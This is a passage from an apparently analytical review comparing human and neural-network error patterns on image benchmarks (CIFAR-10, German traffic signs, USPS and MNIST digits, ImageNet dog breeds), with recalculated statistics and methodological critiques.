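| Official labels | 0.54 |
| Average human answers for the whole class | 0.42 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.34 |

The third row amounts to training on the human confusion matrix, because every cat image gets the same soft label. That brought the network closer to people, but labels for individual images brought it closer still. The confusion matrix therefore misses a predictable part of human disagreement, namely which cats look like dogs.

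Accuracy was a poor predictor of this kind of similarity. Before the extra training, the most accurate of the eight architectures was not among the three closest to people.

Networks trained on human answers were still vulnerable to tiny pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. The team calculated the changes to mislead each network. Training on human labels improved accuracy under a simple version of this attack for five of the eight architectures, in one case from 24% to 35%. A stronger version reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on official labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. A network can therefore learn to spread its answers much as people do and still classify images in a very different way.

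### Thirteen ways of learning from unreliable labels

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used CIFAR-10N to compare the errors of people and networks. They trained networks on the crowd's labels for 40,000 images, tested them on the other 10,000, and judged both people and networks against the official labels. They used ordinary training and twelve methods designed for unreliable labels. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train side by side, and each passes the other the images whose labels it fits most easily, since those labels are less likely to be wrong.

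The networks scored between 84.5% and 90.0%, and the three sets of human labels between 81.9% and 82.8%. The networks can be more accurate than the labels they were trained on because wrong labels partly cancel out. If most pictures of a certain kind of cat are labeled "cat", a network can learn that answer even though many individual labels are wrong. Methods in Wei and colleagues' own tests reached about 95% after training on a single CIFAR-10N label per image.

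Liu and colleagues treated the first labels for all images as one person's answers, the second labels as another's and the third labels as those of a third person, so each "person" in this comparison combines labels from many workers. They built confusion matrices from the images that observers got wrong, comparing one observer's answers with another's. The diagonal cells show how often both gave the same wrong answer.

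The diagonal, where both give the same wrong answer, was strong between networks and much weaker between two people or between a person and a network. Liu and colleagues emphasise that networks repeat one another's mistakes more than they repeat people's. But a network gave the same wrong answer as a person about as often as another person did, and the paper's statistical test found no difference between the person-network and person-person diagonals (p = 0.97).

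The published accuracies allow a rough check with kappa. Liu and colleagues report how often at least one member of a pair was right, which gives the share of images that both got wrong. For two people, the CIFAR-10N totals give only a range for kappa.

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if errors were independent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4.4 to 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Person and ordinary network | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.11 |
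| Ordinary network and co-teaching network | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |

By this measure too, the network agrees with a person about as much as another person does. That is a low standard, since two of Ho-Phuoc's students had a kappa of about 0.27. Adding random clicks to the students' answers until their accuracy fell to 82% would reduce their kappa to about 0.08, so carelessness can account for most of the difference.

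The crowd's errors weren't all random. Wei and colleagues made artificial labels with the same class-by-class error rates as CIFAR-10N but scattered the errors at random within each class. Ordinary training reached 91.0% accuracy with one set of artificial labels and 85.0% with the corresponding human labels. The human errors did more harm because they fell on particular kinds of images, so the network learned consistent mistakes.

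Liu and colleagues also tested whether the networks resembled one another only because they had learned from the same labels. They trained each network on one of the three label sets. In a separate test, they gave each network one of three architectures at random. They scored each pair on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Pairs of networks scored between 0.57 and 1.0, while pairs of a network and a person scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Different labels and architectures therefore didn't remove the resemblance. But all the networks learned from photographs in the same collection, and the scores include no pairs of people for comparison.

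People and networks make different errors, so a network can gain more from being paired with a person than with another network. If a pair counted as correct whenever either member was right, the ordinary network's accuracy would rise from 85.0% to 95.8% with a person and to 92.3% with the best second network. A simple rule that used the person's answer whenever the network had low confidence gained about five points.

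### An asymmetry in difficulty

Liu and colleagues then sorted images by difficulty. When they measured difficulty by how long people took or how much people disagreed, both people and networks were less accurate on the harder images. When they measured it by a network's confidence or the number of networks that got an image right, network accuracy fell steeply on the harder images but human accuracy hardly changed. The fitted lines for people had slopes of 0.11 (for network confidence) and 0.08 (for network agreement), compared with 1.00 for networks. A slope of 0.11 means that human accuracy rises by only 11 percentage points as network confidence goes from 0 to 1.

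The networks' slope of 1.00 is not a useful comparison. Both network lines have intercepts that are zero to fifteen decimal places, which real measurements would almost never produce. Plotting the networks' scores against themselves would give this result, although Liu and colleagues describe testing each network against the other twelve. The human slopes don't have this problem.

The two halves of the asymmetry also seem to be based on different images. Liu and colleagues took their measure of human difficulty from CIFAR-10H, which covers only the test set, while their CIFAR-10N answers cover only the training set.

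The asymmetry almost disappears when one person is compared with one network. The person was right on 83.6% of the images that the ordinary network got right and 72.2% of those it missed, a gap of 11 points. The network was right on 86.7% of the images that the person got right and 76.9% of those the person missed, a gap of 10 points. One person's mistake may be a slip, so it is much weaker evidence about an image than the combined answers of 51 people. Combining networks helps less, because they tend to make the same errors.

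An invented example shows how this could produce the asymmetry. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are hard for everyone, 150 are hard only for networks and 800 are easy. People and networks each correctly classify half of the images they find hard and 97% of the rest.

- Sorted by human difficulty, network accuracy is 50% on the hard images and 90% on the others, a gap of 40 points.
- Sorted by network difficulty, human accuracy is 85% on the hard images and 97% on the others, a gap of 12 points.

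If one human answer in seven is a random click, the last two figures fall to about 75% and 85%. This 10-point gap is close to what Liu and colleagues found. Random clicks lower human accuracy on all images but reduce the gap only slightly. The gap is small mainly because people recognise most of the images that networks find hard. Some of those images may be hard because of the wrong training labels, which Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise. Networks trained on the official labels might therefore show less asymmetry.

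### Similar confusions without class labels

In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) compared people with a convolutional network trained without class labels, using a form of self-supervised learning. During training, the program made two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It adjusted the network to give similar outputs for versions of the same photograph and different outputs for versions of different photographs. The training photographs came from CIFAR-100, a related benchmark whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.

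The researchers then froze the network and showed it ten labelled examples of each CIFAR-10 class. For each class, they averaged the network's internal values for the ten examples into a prototype, then assigned every other image to the class with the nearest prototype. The resulting confusion matrix had a rank correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the CIFAR-10H matrix, whichever layer they used. A network trained with labels had lower correlations in its early layers and similar correlations in its later layers.

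A very simple pattern could produce much of these correlations. Suppose two confusion matrices share only a broad ordering, in which correct answers are most common, confusions among animals or among vehicles come next, and confusions between an animal and a vehicle are rarest. If the order within each of these three groups is random, the expected rank correlation is still about 0.81 over all 100 cells, or 0.75 without the diagonal. Kataoka and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the network separates animals from vehicles, but much weaker evidence that it confuses the same particular animals as people do.

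Their result does show that a network can learn this broad pattern of confusions without being told which photographs belong together, because cats and dogs look more alike in the photographs than cats and ships do.

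## German traffic signs: speed limits, danger signs and one overexposed sign

On CIFAR-10, the broad split between animals and vehicles can explain much of the similarity between human and network confusions. Traffic signs fall into even clearer groups, because their designers give signs of the same kind the same shape and colours and change only the number or icon inside. In 2011 a group at Ruhr University Bochum held a competition on images of German signs and tested people on the same images. The group also published results for much simpler programs, so we can check whether those programs make the same confusions that people and networks share.

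### The images and the people

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of 51,840 colour images of signs in 43 classes. The images come from about ten hours of daytime video filmed from a moving car. The signs measure between 15×15 and 222×193 pixels, and many are blurry, dark or partly hidden. The test set contains 12,630 images. The team labelled the signs in the full video frames, so a label can be correct even when the sign is unreadable in the cropped image.

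The camera films a sign many times as the car approaches it. Each physical sign occurs only once in the benchmark but contributes 30 images, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *gtsrb dataset*. The team kept all 30 together when dividing the data, so no network trained on other views of a test sign. The 12,630 test images therefore show only 421 different signs.

People saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with extra contrast, and clicked one of 43 buttons. In one experiment, 32 people each classified about 400 random images, so every test image received exactly one answer. Together they got 98.84% right. This is a good estimate of average accuracy, but the individual scores are poor estimates of each person's accuracy, because at that rate a person makes four or five mistakes in 400 images, and luck alone typically changes the number by about two. Someone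 with a low score may have had harder images.

Stallkamp and colleagues had one person classify all 12,630 test images. To choose that person, they gave eight candidates the same 500 images from outside the test set. The most accurate candidate then classified the test set over several sessions and scored 99.22%. Because the selection used separate images, luck in that round could not inflate the final score. However, the "best person" was chosen from only eight candidates, and 500 images are too few to rank careful people reliably.

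Some human errors had nothing to do with vision. In an earlier round, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), 36 people classified a different set of images. The program moved on as soon as they clicked, and some of them reported clicking the wrong button by accident. The team expected changes to the program to raise the human score, but the average was about 98.8% in both rounds. (The 2011 results table prints 99.81%, but the accuracies for each group of signs imply 98.81%.)

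### 68 errors against 98

| Observer | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 98 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 146 |
| Single convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest | 96.14% | 487 |
| Linear classifier | 95.68% | 545 |

In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) built the committee by training five networks on the original images and five more on each of four versions with adjusted contrast, then averaging the 25 outputs. They report that it beat humans by a factor of two, which is true of the average person, but the best person made only 1.4 times as many errors as the committee.

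The committee's averaging matters a lot. *MicronNet* (2018) lists a single network of the same design at 98.5%, below the average person's score. Nobody measured a committee of people, so the main result compares 25 networks with one person.

Stallkamp and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two observers who judge the same images, to check whether the committee's lead over the best person could be luck. The test uses only the images that one observer got right and the other got wrong, since the rest favour neither, and measures how evenly those images divide between the two. If the observers were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one who was right on any of these images.

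The paper gives only the result of the test, p = 0.01366. With 68 and 98 errors, one set of counts produces that value under the standard formula:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 12,473 | 89 |
| Committee wrong | 59 | 9 |

(89 − 59)² / (89 + 59) = 900 / 148 ≈ 6.08

A result of 6.08 or more would occur about 1.4% of the time if the observers were equally good. But the test treats every image as a separate trial, even though up to 30 images show the same sign. If the 148 disagreements had come in pairs from the same sign, there would be only 74 separate trials and p would rise to about 0.08. The committee's lead over this one person is therefore less certain than the published figure suggests.

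The committee and the person were both wrong on the same nine images, compared with about half an image expected if their errors were independent. Kappa is about 0.10, but this value is very rough because both made so few errors that a single hard sign could account for all nine shared ones.

The published results give a partial baseline for agreement between people. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the best person did significantly better than the 32 others (p < 0.001). Given the error counts, a p-value that low is possible only if the two sets of human answers shared at least 16 errors. Kappa between them is therefore at least 0.12, and could be much higher. So people probably agreed with each other more than the best person agreed with the committee, but the published figures don't show how much more.

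### Different weak groups, similar confusions

Stallkamp and colleagues divided the 43 classes into six groups of similar signs. Derestriction signs mark the end of a restriction, and mandatory signs are blue. The "unique" group contains signs that are easy to tell apart by their overall design, such as the diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The number of errors is in brackets.

| Group | Test images | Committee | Best person | Average person |
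|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 4,170 | 99.47% (22) | 98.32% (70) | 97.63% (99) |
| Other prohibitions | 1,500 | 99.93% (1) | 99.87% (2) | 99.93% (1) |
| Derestriction | 360 | 99.72% (1) | 98.89% (4) | 98.89% (4) |
| Mandatory | 1,770 | 99.89% (2) | 100% (0) | 99.72% (5) |
| Danger | 2,790 | 99.07% (26) | 99.21% (22) | 98.67% (37) |
| Unique | 2,040 | 99.22% (16) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

Speed limits account for 71% of the best person's errors but only a third of the images. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this mainly to low resolution, which makes single digits hard to tell apart. The committee makes 32% of its errors on speed limits, almost exactly their share of the images. It does worse on danger signs, which account for 38% of its errors but 22% of the images. Danger signs make up 22% of the best person's errors, in line with their share of the images.

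People and networks did worst on different groups of signs, but they made similar confusions. Both mostly mistook speed limits for other speed limits and danger signs for other danger signs, so they recognised the type of sign but not the number or icon. People, for example, confused the exclamation mark of the general danger sign with the traffic-light sign, and the sign for bends with the one for crossing deer. The bend and deer signs both have dark pixels along a diagonal, which may be all that remains visible in a tiny image.

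The committee ranked the correct class second in more than 80% of its errors. Its confidence also tended to be low on the images it misclassified, and Cireşan and colleagues found that rejecting the least certain 1% of images reduced the error rate on the rest from 0.54% to 0.24%.

One error pattern does look quite unlike a person's. A single right-of-way sign, a diamond with a yellow centre, caused more than 15% of the committee's errors, or at least 11 of the 68. The committee got about half of the sign's 30 images wrong, all of them overexposed so that the yellow was mostly lost. People generally have no trouble with this class, because the diamond shape is enough to identify it.

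This suggests that the committee depended on the yellow centre more than people do, but the evidence is a single sign, and a few overexposed diamonds in the training set might have prevented the problem. The committee also failed on a few signs with reflections or graffiti, and on two images where an inaccurate annotation had put the sign off-centre, all of which people find easy. The off-centre images are a poor test of strategy, though, because the committee used only the part of each image inside the annotated box.

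Damaged signs also caused more errors for networks than for people in the 2011 round. Mandatory signs that tell drivers to pass on the left or right usually stand close to the ground, where stickers and spray paint often make them harder to read. People got 99.72% of all mandatory signs right, compared with 97.89% for the best entry, which combined a convolutional network with another kind of network.

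### The same clusters in much simpler programs

The confusions within speed limits and within danger signs could mean that the committee works somewhat like a person. The random forest and the linear classifier are a good check on this, because neither works much like human vision or learns its own visual features.

The linear classifier and the random forest both used a fixed description of each image called a histogram of oriented gradients. A program scales the image to 40×40 pixels, divides it into cells of 5×5 pixels and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives a list of 1,568 numbers that describe edges but not colour. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The random forest has 500 decision trees, each of which classifies the image by a series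 of yes-or-no questions about individual numbers, and the trees then vote on the class.

Stallkamp and colleagues found the same two groups of confusions in both programs. The table shows how much of each observer's total error came from these groups.

| Observer | Speed limits | Danger signs | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 71% | 22% | 94% |
| Random forest | 35% | 45% | 80% |
| Committee | 32% | 38% | 71% |
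| Linear classifier | 35% | 32% | 68% |
| Single convolutional network | 27% | 26% | 53% |
| Share of test images | 33% | 22% | 55% |

A linear classifier that adds up edge measurements makes the same broad confusions as a person, so those confusions are no evidence that the committee recognises signs as people do. Signs within a group look alike, which is enough to produce the pattern in very different procedures. The simple programs also match the best person more closely than the committee does in which groups they found hardest. The person, the forest and the linear classifier were all least accurate on speed limits, derestriction signs and danger signs. The committee's three least accurate groups included the unique signs instead of the derestriction signs, mainly because of the overexposed diamond.

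The imbalance in the training images probably doesn't fully explain the linear classifier's clusters. Speed limits make up a third of the images, so the classifier tends to mistake all kinds of round signs for them. But the forest, whose trees each learn from a different random sample, had both clusters too, even though Stallkamp and colleagues report that the imbalance did not affect it.

An even simpler method, a nearest-neighbour program, gave a similar result in 2011. It compared each image's edge measurements with those of every training image and classified the sign using the three closest matches. It got only 74% of all signs right, with 61% on speed limits, 54% on danger signs and 99% on unique signs. People in that round were also least accurate on speed limits and danger signs and most accurate on unique signs.

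The single convolutional network, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, is the exception, because its errors did not cluster in the two groups. These groups produced slightly fewer of its errors than expected from their share of the images. The network passes the outputs of its early layers as well as its last one to the final classifier, which therefore uses both small details and the overall layout. The pattern that people share with the committee thus also appears in two programs that aren't neural networks, but not in this convolutional network.

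Agreement on individual images can mislead in the same way. McNemar's test between the forest and the linear classifier gave p = 0.00865, which is consistent with 272 shared errors, whereas independent errors would give about 21. Kappa for the two programs is about 0.51, far above the 0.10 between the committee and the best person. Both programs worked from the same edge measurements, so neither could use anything those measurements missed, even though a vote among decision trees and a weighted sum are very different procedures.

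### Small signs and close signs

People and programs were all least accurate on the smallest images, which is another reason their errors would coincide even without a shared strategy.

Human accuracy kept rising with image size, while the programs got worse again on very large images. The best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the average person made none above 75 pixels. Very large images show signs close to the car, which move quickly across the camera's view and often appear smeared or doubled. People evidently recognized these signs more reliably than the programs did.

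The difference is weaker evidence about strategy than it seems, because people could use detail in the large signs that the programs lost through rescaling. The committee rescaled every sign to 48×48 pixels, and the single network rescaled them to 32×32. There are also few very large images, so one badly filmed sign can noticeably lower a program's score.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still lists signs that are blurred, partly hidden or degraded by distance as one of four main challenges. Its benchmark combines datasets from many countries, with more than a million images in 454 classes, and includes a separate test for such signs.

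### Later results

A convolutional network tops the benchmark's public leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, with 99.71%, or about 37 errors, and the committee is second. The leaderboard lists people only at their 98.84% average and omits the one person who scored 99.22%. Haloi (2015), in *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks*, calls this average the best human performance.

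*Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo, 2017) describes the leading network. It is a single network with three spatial transformers, small added networks that learn to shift, rotate and scale the image so that the sign is easier to classify. Without them, the same basic network scored between 98.31% and 98.81%, depending on the training method, which was again slightly below the average person.

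Arcos-García and colleagues compared 32 combinations of design and training method on the 12,630 test images, and chose the one with the highest score at any point in training. Its 99.71% therefore probably owes a little to luck. Stallkamp and colleagues chose the best person using other images, so that person's score did not have this advantage.

Haloi reports a higher score of 99.81%, or 24 errors, for a network that isn't on the leaderboard. However, some of the scores for individual sign groups can't be right. Haloi gives 99.95% for derestriction signs, but the test set has only 360 of them, so a single error would lower the score to 99.72%. In any case, 24 errors spread over six groups are too few to compare with other results.

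No one seems to have published a retest of people on the full German test set. The closest is a small experiment in *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), which tests whether slightly altered signs would be harder for attackers to disguise from a program. The researchers recruited 118 people online and excluded ten for unusually low accuracy. Each participant saw a legend and then classified 14 artificial images of signs from seven classes. Those who saw the standard designs averaged 94% accuracy.

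That is almost five points below the 2012 average, but the difference has several possible explanations. Some of the seven classes are easy to confuse, such as the ban on overtaking and the ban on overtaking by trucks. The participants spent about four minutes on the task, and one mistake in 14 lowers a score by seven points. None of the seven classes was a speed limit, so the experiment can't show whether other people share the best person's main weakness.

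## Handwritten digits: too few errors to compare

The best person's 98 errors on the traffic signs were already few for a comparison across 43 classes. Handwritten digits have only ten classes, but people and networks read them so well that they make even fewer errors. Most of the evidence comes from the USPS digits, which a program cut out of ZIP codes on American envelopes, and from the larger MNIST set.

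### Three human scores on the postal digits

The USPS test set contains 2,007 digits, each 16×16 pixels. Three groups have measured how well people read them.

| Experiment | Participants | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T Bell Laboratories, early 1990s | two members of the lab | 2.5% |
| Dong, Xiong and Suen, 2002 | four people | 1.51% |
| Chaaban and Scheessele | four students | 2.57%, or 2.37% without four mislabelled digits |

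Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, give the AT&T result and say only that two of their colleagues labelled the test set by hand. This is probably the same test as the one in a 1991 internal AT&T report. Chaaban and Scheessele, in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, asked that report's authors for a copy, but they couldn't produce one.

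Chaaban and Scheessele ran their own experiment partly for this reason and partly because they saw two flaws in the 2002 one. Dong, Xiong and Suen had printed about 120 digits on each sheet of paper, so a person who was unsure about one digit could compare it with the others. The participants also wrote their answers by hand, and whoever typed them into a spreadsheet could have misread some.

Chaaban and Scheessele attribute the lower error rate of 1.51% to this design. Comparing digits on a sheet could well have helped people, but misread answers should have raised the error rate, because misreading is more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. The participants may also have been better or more careful readers. Each experiment had four people, too few for the published scores to distinguish between these explanations.

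In the new experiment, the students saw one digit at a time on a screen, in random order, and answered with a mouse. Three of them made 47 errors each and the fourth made 65. Four of the official labels were clearly wrong, as Dong, Xiong and Suen had already noticed. Removing those digits took four errors off each student's total, so all four students had been marked wrong on all four digits. The average error rate fell from 2.57% to 2.37%.

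This correction changes accuracy only slightly but has a larger effect on the number of shared errors. If two students each made 43 other errors independently, they would share about one by chance. The four wrong labels would raise that to about five and produce a kappa of 0.08, even if there were no similarity in how the students read.

The two AT&T readers agreed much more than that. Each differed from the official labels on 2.5% of the digits, or about 50, and from the other reader on 2.5%. Their answers differed whenever only one of them was wrong, so at least 25 of each reader's 50 errors must have been on the same digits. Kappa was at least 0.49, compared with about 0.27 for two of Ho-Phuoc's students on CIFAR-10.

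Much of that agreement probably comes from damaged images. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues explain in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that the program that separated the digits sometimes cut off part of one or included ink from its neighbour. A piece of a 7, for example, could look like a 1 but still be labelled 7. They estimate that this affected about 2% of the test set, or around 40 digits. That is enough to account for every error the two readers must have shared, and a network would probably miss many of the same digits.

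One inattentive person can also distort a human score when errors are this rare. In *Human Performance in Recognition of Handwritten ZIP Codes from the CEDAR Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2008), four students each read 436 whole ZIP codes, and one of them made 39 of the 60 errors. Some of that student's errors were on easy ZIP codes, so the researchers suspected lapses of attention. Leaving the student out cut the average error rate from 3.44% to 1.61%.

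### Where the 0.2% for MNIST comes from

MNIST contains 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each 28×28 pixels. Researchers often quote a human error rate of 0.2% for MNIST. LeCun and colleagues gave this figure in the mid-1990s as "our estimate of human performance", without describing an experiment. The AT&T group had tested only a small subsample of the digits.

Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, says that nobody had determined the human error rate for the whole MNIST test set. He credits the estimate of about 0.2% to Simard and colleagues, but their text gives a human error rate only for the postal digits. In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues reported that a committee of 35 networks made 23 errors on MNIST, and described this as the first time a program had come close to the human rate.

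An older measurement suggests that 0.2% may be too low. MNIST's creators took its digits from two collections published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high school students. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that a person read about 98.5% of the students' digits correctly. *Cold Case* (Yadav, 2019) traced the MNIST test digits back to their writers and found that students had written 5,001 of the 10,000. At an error rate of 1.5%, a person would misread about 75 of the students' digits, so the error rate on the full test set would be at least 0.75%. That is almost four times the usual figure, but it is only a rough guide because it relies on one person's score.

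The newest human data come from Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio's *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), which recruited 480 people online to label MNIST digits and artificial ambiguous ones. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The most common answer differed from the official label on about 3% of 3,045 MNIST images. The researchers deliberately included many digits that had been hard for a simple network to learn, so this figure is not an error rate for MNIST as a whole.

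Pavlovic and colleagues also found that digits people disagree on are harder for a network. They trained LeNet, the early convolutional design that Ho-Phuoc also used, on 2,131 of these images. It correctly classified 94% of the test digits that people had agreed on and 72% of those they hadn't.

Networks trained on the full set do far better. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (2023) lists convolutional networks with error rates from 0.23% to 0.40%. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) reports a best accuracy of 99.84%, or 16 errors, for a network with capsule layers, which group their outputs so that each group can describe one part of the image. No one appears to have published a human error rate measured on all 10,000 test digits, so it's unclear how much more accurate such networks are than people.

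### Which digits get confused

Keysers compared the errors of four programs on MNIST: a convolutional network, a support vector machine (which learns boundaries between classes), and two programs that match each digit against stored examples. Of the 10,000 digits, 127 were misread by at least one program. Keysers thought some of these were impossible to tell apart from the image alone, such as certain 3s and 5s, 4s and 9s, or 8s and 9s. All four programs were marked wrong on one digit that was labeled 9 but looked more like a 4.

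People presumably struggle with the same pairs, but none of the human studies of USPS or MNIST digits described here reports which digits people confused. These studies therefore don't allow the comparison for 4s and 9s that Ho-Phuoc made for cats and dogs.

Even between two programs, the comparison is difficult. Keysers lists the digits that each program missed, along with their labels, which gives these counts:

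| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 42 |
| Program that matches outlines | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 63 |

The outline program has a real weakness on 9s. The network seems weakest on 5s and 6s, but this could easily be luck. If its 42 errors had fallen at random on ten equally hard digits, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one digit having seven or more errors.

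The network nevertheless shared 17 to 20 errors with each of the other three programs, where chance would give less than one. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.41, which is higher than for Ho-Phuoc's students, even though these programs work in very different ways. The four programs had only eight errors in common: two 5s and one each of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9. So the programs agreed strongly on individual images but shared no clear weak class.

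### What a ceiling does to the numbers

A person with an error rate of 0.2% on MNIST would make 20 errors, an average of two per digit. With two errors in about 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a digit's error rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest. The usual formula, which Yadav applies to overall error rates, would give a lower limit below zero here.

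Ranking the digits is no more reliable. A digit with no errors has an interval from 0 to 0.37%, and one with five errors has an interval from 0.16% to 1.16%. The intervals overlap, so even five errors against none is weak evidence that one digit is harder. If 20 errors fell at random on ten equally hard digits, at least one digit would have five or more errors about 40% of the time, and a researcher could report it as the "weakest digit" even though it was no harder than the rest.

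Mislabelled or unreadable digits cause a different problem by making errors coincide. Suppose a person and a network each make 20 errors on 10,000 digits. If the errors are independent, the two will share 0.04 errors on average, so even one shared error looks remarkable. The table shows what happens when the person and the network are both marked wrong on every mislabelled or unreadable digit, while their other errors remain independent.

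| Bad digits that both "miss" | Share of each observer's errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.50 |

Five bad digits, or 0.05% of the test set, would thus produce nearly the same kappa as two students had on CIFAR-10. Almost all of the shared errors would come from those five digits. The same thing happens on larger benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 networks missed, compared with 11.1% overall.

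MNIST probably has enough doubtful labels for this to matter. The 3% that Pavlovic and colleagues found is about 90 images. Even if the official label matched most people's answer on every other digit, 90 of the 70,000 labels would be doubtful, or about 13 per 10,000. The best networks make only about 16 errors on the 10,000-image test set, so doubtful labels could account for a large part of those errors.

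More images would reduce the uncertainty. Yadav reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had prepared but never released. Together with the 10,000 released digits, an error rate of 0.2% would mean about 12 errors per digit class and an interval from 0.10% to 0.35%. But someone would have to read all 60,000 without lapses of attention, and the larger test set would contain more bad labels.

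### Harder digits

A comparison by digit does exist for MNIST-1D, a set of artificial one-dimensional signals loosely based on the ten digits. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020) reports that an experienced person classified almost 96% of them correctly and a convolutional network 94%. Both had the most trouble with 2s and 7s, and some with 4s. The person also had trouble with 9s, and the network with 1s.

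*Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) takes this similarity as a sign that the network had learned meaningful patterns rather than quirks of the data. The similarity doesn't show this, because classes that look alike are enough to produce it, as with the traffic signs. The 2020 paper suggests that the network may be unable to learn some of the methods people use, such as working out how two parts of a signal fit together. One person's errors are also too little evidence to say which digits people in general find hard.

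*Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a more direct way to compare networks with people when both make few errors. The researchers created artificial digits that pairs of networks classified differently, and asked people to judge 20 for each pair. When two networks disagree about a digit, a person's answer can match at most one of them. People also judged 100 ordinary MNIST digits, but these can hardly show which network is more like a person, since people and networks nearly always classify them correctly.

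## Dog breeds: classes that are hard for people and not for networks

Almost everyone can name the ten digits and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but many people don't know enough about dogs to name their breeds. The breeds that people most often get wrong can therefore differ from the ones a network most often gets wrong.

### Ten breeds after eleven minutes of practice

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested people and networks on ten dog breeds from ImageNet, including the dalmatian, the basenji and the Pekingese. They chose dogs because they expected related classes to be hard to tell apart. They recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first had to look at 25 labelled photographs of each breed, which typically took about 11 minutes, or less than three seconds per photograph. During the test, participants could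 point at a breed's name to see its 25 examples again, so they didn't have to remember what each breed looked like.

On 50 clean photographs, people averaged 92.9%, excluding one participant who scored 8%, slightly below chance. Dodge and Karam describe people and networks as about equally accurate on clean images. Their three convolutional networks had already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the ten breeds, with more than a thousand labelled photographs per class on average. Dodge and Karam then replaced each network's last layer and trained the new one on the 250 photographs that people had studied. With those photographs at hand, people roughly matched networks that had learned from far more pictures of each breed. But each person made only three or four errors on average on the clean photographs, too few to show which breeds were hardest.

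Dodge and Karam then blurred other photographs or added random noise, at five strengths each. They showed the worst version of a photograph first and a milder one only after a wrong answer, so that nobody could rely on having seen a clearer version. Participants could take their time, unlike in a second study by the same researchers, which showed images only briefly. People were more accurate than the networks under both distortions, even when the networks had trained on distorted pictures. To compare errors, Dodge and Karam removed the diagonals from the confusion matrices and correlated the remaining cells. They generally found no significant correlation between people's errors and the networks' errors.

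The small test accounts for some of this. Each distortion had 100 photographs, while ten breeds allow 90 different confusions. If a network had exactly the same tendencies as people, and the rates of the 90 confusions had a standard deviation equal to their average, the expected correlation would be only about 0.6 with 50 errors and about 0.3 with ten. Too few errors could therefore hide a resemblance at mild distortion, but probably not at strong distortion. At the strongest levels, the networks trained on clean pictures gave most images the same one or two answers, which would itself weaken the correlation.

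### A thousand classes and 120 breeds

Ten breeds with examples on screen are much easier than the whole of ImageNet, which has about 120. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, examined the errors behind ImageNet's usual human error rate of 5.1%. The person who labelled the images had practised on 500 others first. GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that won the 2014 competition, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images, also with five guesses for each. The researchers looked at each error and judged its cause:

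| Cause | Person (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar classes, such as dog breeds | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Not realising that the right class was on the list | 18 (24%) | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 (5%) | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Toy, drawing or other abstract version | 0 | 6 (6%) |

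(The remaining errors came from wrong labels and rarer causes.)

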